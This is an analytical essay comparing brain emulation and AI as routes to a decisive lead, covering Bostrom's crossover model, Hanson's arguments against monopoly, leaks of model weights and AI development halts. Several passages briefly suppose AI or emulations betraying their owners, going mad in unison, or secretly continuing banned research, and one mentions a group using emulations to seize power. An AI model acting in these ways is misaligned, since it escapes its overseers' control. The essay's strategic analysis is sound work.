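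The opposing view is that an emulation copies a working design without anyone having to understand it, so human-level workers could appear all at once when researchers find the last missing piece. Bostrom himself says that until then the simulated brain might behave like one having a severe seizure, and that even the people working on it might not know how many faults remained.

One participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* agreed that emulation was particularly likely to cause a big jump, but thought the same reasoning made emulation less likely to happen. There are many steps between learning a few useful principles from the brain and copying it in full. If researchers understand more at each step, they will probably use what they learn to build capable AI before they can emulate a person. A sudden jump requires understanding of the brain to stay very poor while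 scanning and computing become very good.

Even a sudden success in brain emulation would not cause a fast takeoff if the world's chips could run only a few thousand emulations. AI is less limited in this way, because a new model can usually run immediately on the chips that ran the old one.

### What short leads in AI show

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and about a year passed before a rival had a clearly comparable model. In July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4, Meta released downloadable weights for a model that did about as well on many standard tests. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a similar model only four months later. The lead has moved repeatedly between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

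No company has turned a lead of this kind into anything like control of the industry, let alone the world. This is good evidence that AI leads are short under ordinary conditions. It is weaker evidence about secret leads, because a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it. Test scores may also fail to capture differences that matter in long projects.

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons, and that every month of lead will matter for safety. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expects AI that can do any remote job by about 2027, and vastly superhuman AI about a year later because the earlier AI would greatly speed up AI research.

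In *Life's Story Continues*, a 2008 essay on evolution, Yudkowsky gives a general reason not to rely on past experience here. Most innovations open up new possibilities without changing how the search for improvements works. A few, such as sexual reproduction, do change it, but they make up little of the historical record. Yudkowsky concludes that we can't tell from a history without self-improvement what self-improvement would do. Hanson replied that an innovation's impact depends on much more than whether it changes the search.

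A model in *Superintelligence* shows how a short lead could grow. At first, people do all the research, and AI capability doubles every 18 months. Eventually the AI contributes as much to the research as people do, which Bostrom calls the crossover. Its contribution then keeps growing with its capability, while further improvement keeps getting easier. The next doubling takes only 7.5 months, and capability rises without limit as the time since the crossover approaches 18 months. Suppose a follower is six months behind on the same path and learns nothing from the leader. If the leader's capability at the crossover is 1, the gap develops as follows.

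| Months after the leader's crossover | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.3 times |
| 12 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 times |
| 17 | 25 | 3.2 | 8 times |
| 17.9 | 260 | 3.8 | 69 times |

For most of this period, the six-month lead looks much like the leads of recent years. It becomes overwhelming only in the last few weeks, so an observer in the twelfth month could easily conclude that the follower was keeping up. Bostrom offers the model only as an illustration, and physical limits would eventually stop the growth. The model also depends on improvement continuing to get easier. If it got harder fast enough, AI research could speed up for a while without leading to runaway growth, and the lead would stay modest.

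### Why Hanson expects no monopoly

Hanson thinks that leads depend mainly on how easily others can learn what the leader knows. In *Emulations Go Foom*, he observes that life gained a vast lead over nonliving matter, and humans over other animals, because innovations could hardly pass between them. Chimpanzees couldn't copy human farming. The first farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because their neighbours could copy them. Competing human teams are more like neighbouring farmers than like humans and chimpanzees, whether they work on emulation or AI.

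He also expected dozens of groups to try to produce an emulation once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The prize would be so large that they might try even if imitators were likely to profit more than they did.

Hanson's example of self-improving technology is the work of Doug Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. Engelbart correctly saw that people could use computers to build better tools for using computers, and that a team could improve very quickly by concentrating on this. He also foresaw the main features of later software, but his team did not come to dominate computing. Hanson thinks that who gained from computers depended more on differences in culture, competing standards, marketing and regulation than on understanding the key ideas.

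This is a useful warning against assuming that a lead in tools always grows into dominance. But Engelbart's tools still depended on people to have the ideas and write the programs, and he could not copy his best engineers. A company whose AI did most of its research would depend much less on people. Hanson's point about leaks applies better to AI, as long as rivals can learn and use the leader's methods before those methods are out of date.

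AI is particularly exposed to leaks. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner warns that American safety efforts would be mostly irrelevant if others stole the weights of an AI that could do any remote job. Companies also share much of their work openly. In a paper on openness in AI, Bostrom suggests that publishing source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities could make competition tighter at a critical time.

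An emulation project has more protection than an AI project, because a rival that learned all its methods would still need a scan. But Bostrom notes that one brain might be enough for most economic purposes, because an emulation's owner could train copies of it in many different fields.

Capable AI would weaken this protection too. A rival could use a powerful AI to work out the neuroscience and direct a human scan, perhaps in a little over a year. An owner that spent decades reaching emulation first could therefore lose its lead to an AI company with no experience in neuroscience.

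### Are familiar minds more trustworthy?

Salamon considers emulations a "relatively known quantity" compared with AI, because they would start with human values. People have long experience of judging one another, and a government could choose to emulate someone whose whole career it had watched. The government would know much less about how an AI trained on text would behave in an unfamiliar situation.

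The LessWrong analysis disputes this advantage. Researchers can already see more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and by the time emulation works, they will have put far more effort into testing and training AI. A slightly inaccurate emulation might behave like someone drunk or insane, and even a perfect one would be in a situation no human has ever been in. Yudkowsky similarly worried that a group of clever emulations might seem nice at first and then all slowly go mad in the same way.

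Whether an emulation or an AI is more trustworthy probably depends on how much the owner changes the emulation. An owner can form a reasonable opinion of a faithful copy of a trusted official doing her usual job. But as Bostrom points out, knowing what a mind can do now is different from knowing how it will respond to changes meant to make it cleverer. Careful engineers could design an AI so that they understood both. Nobody understands current language models that well, so an emulation might still be more trustworthy where the work is narrow and a betrayal would be disastrous.

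### When emulation could still give an advantage

If governments imposed a lasting halt on AI development, after a serious accident or for fear of one, emulation would lose its strongest competitor. The first owner of emulations could copy experts while rivals had only people and older software. Governments might also accept emulations more readily than AI because they would be dealing with human minds.

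If the halt began soon, it would have to last more than twenty years, because even on Schons's optimistic dates researchers would need that long to reach human emulation without better AI. If it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have only a 36% chance of lasting twenty years. Even during the halt, emulations would have to compete with existing AI models unless governments banned those too. A government worried enough to stop AI might also stop emulation research, because that research could help others build brain-like AI and emulated researchers could secretly continue the banned work.

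A halt might instead begin after AI had become good enough to help build an emulation, which would cut the wait to about a year. Early spending on emulation would then gain an owner very little, because the AI would soon redo most of the work. The LessWrong analysis estimates that $100 million spent beforehand would bring emulation forward by about 0.3 months. Even if the halt lasted exactly as long as needed to make this money most useful, the money would add less than one percentage point to the chance of finishing an emulation before the halt collapsed.

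**Some jobs require a particular trusted person.** A president might want her own judgement available in ten crises at once, or a government might trust only one veteran engineer to decide whether an AI's weapon design was safe. A few copies might be enough, so the cost would matter less. A large state could afford several at about $350 million a year each.

But the living person can usually do the job with AI's help, and the scan would kill her. The first emulations might also be generic ones that lacked her memories, which would defeat the purpose of copying her. Other people would also have to accept the copy's authority. A general might not obey an emulated president, and a foreign government might not believe that an emulated negotiator was who it claimed to be.

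When work needs trusted people but not one particular person, hiring more of them would be far cheaper than emulation. Twenty emulations would cost about $7 billion a year, enough to pay 17,500 senior professionals $200 an hour for 2,000 hours each. Emulation makes sense for such work only if the owner cannot find enough people it trusts, as might be true of a small group planning to seize power.

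Very cheap emulations, needing only 20 chips each, could compete with AI in much skilled work. One way to make them this cheap is distillation, which means training a smaller network to imitate a larger one. The training data would not be prohibitively expensive, since running one emulation for a subjective year at five times human speed would cost about $70 million.

The LessWrong analysis suggests that distillation could probably reproduce a person's next few seconds of behaviour at a reasonable cost, but is much less confident about the months or years of thought that research requires. Collecting the data could also mean putting a conscious person through years of artificial tests.

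Even if distillation works, the human brain evolved under tight physical limits, and much of its activity is for moving and maintaining a body. A faithful copy would keep much of that inefficiency, whereas an AI designed for the job would not. Yudkowsky argued that any technique that could make emulations a thousand times more efficient without driving them insane could also make them more intelligent. Engineers who understood the brain that well could probably use the same knowledge to improve their AI, so efficient emulations might have only a short time to compete. The gains would go mainly to whoever already had the most chips, probably one of the leaders in AI.
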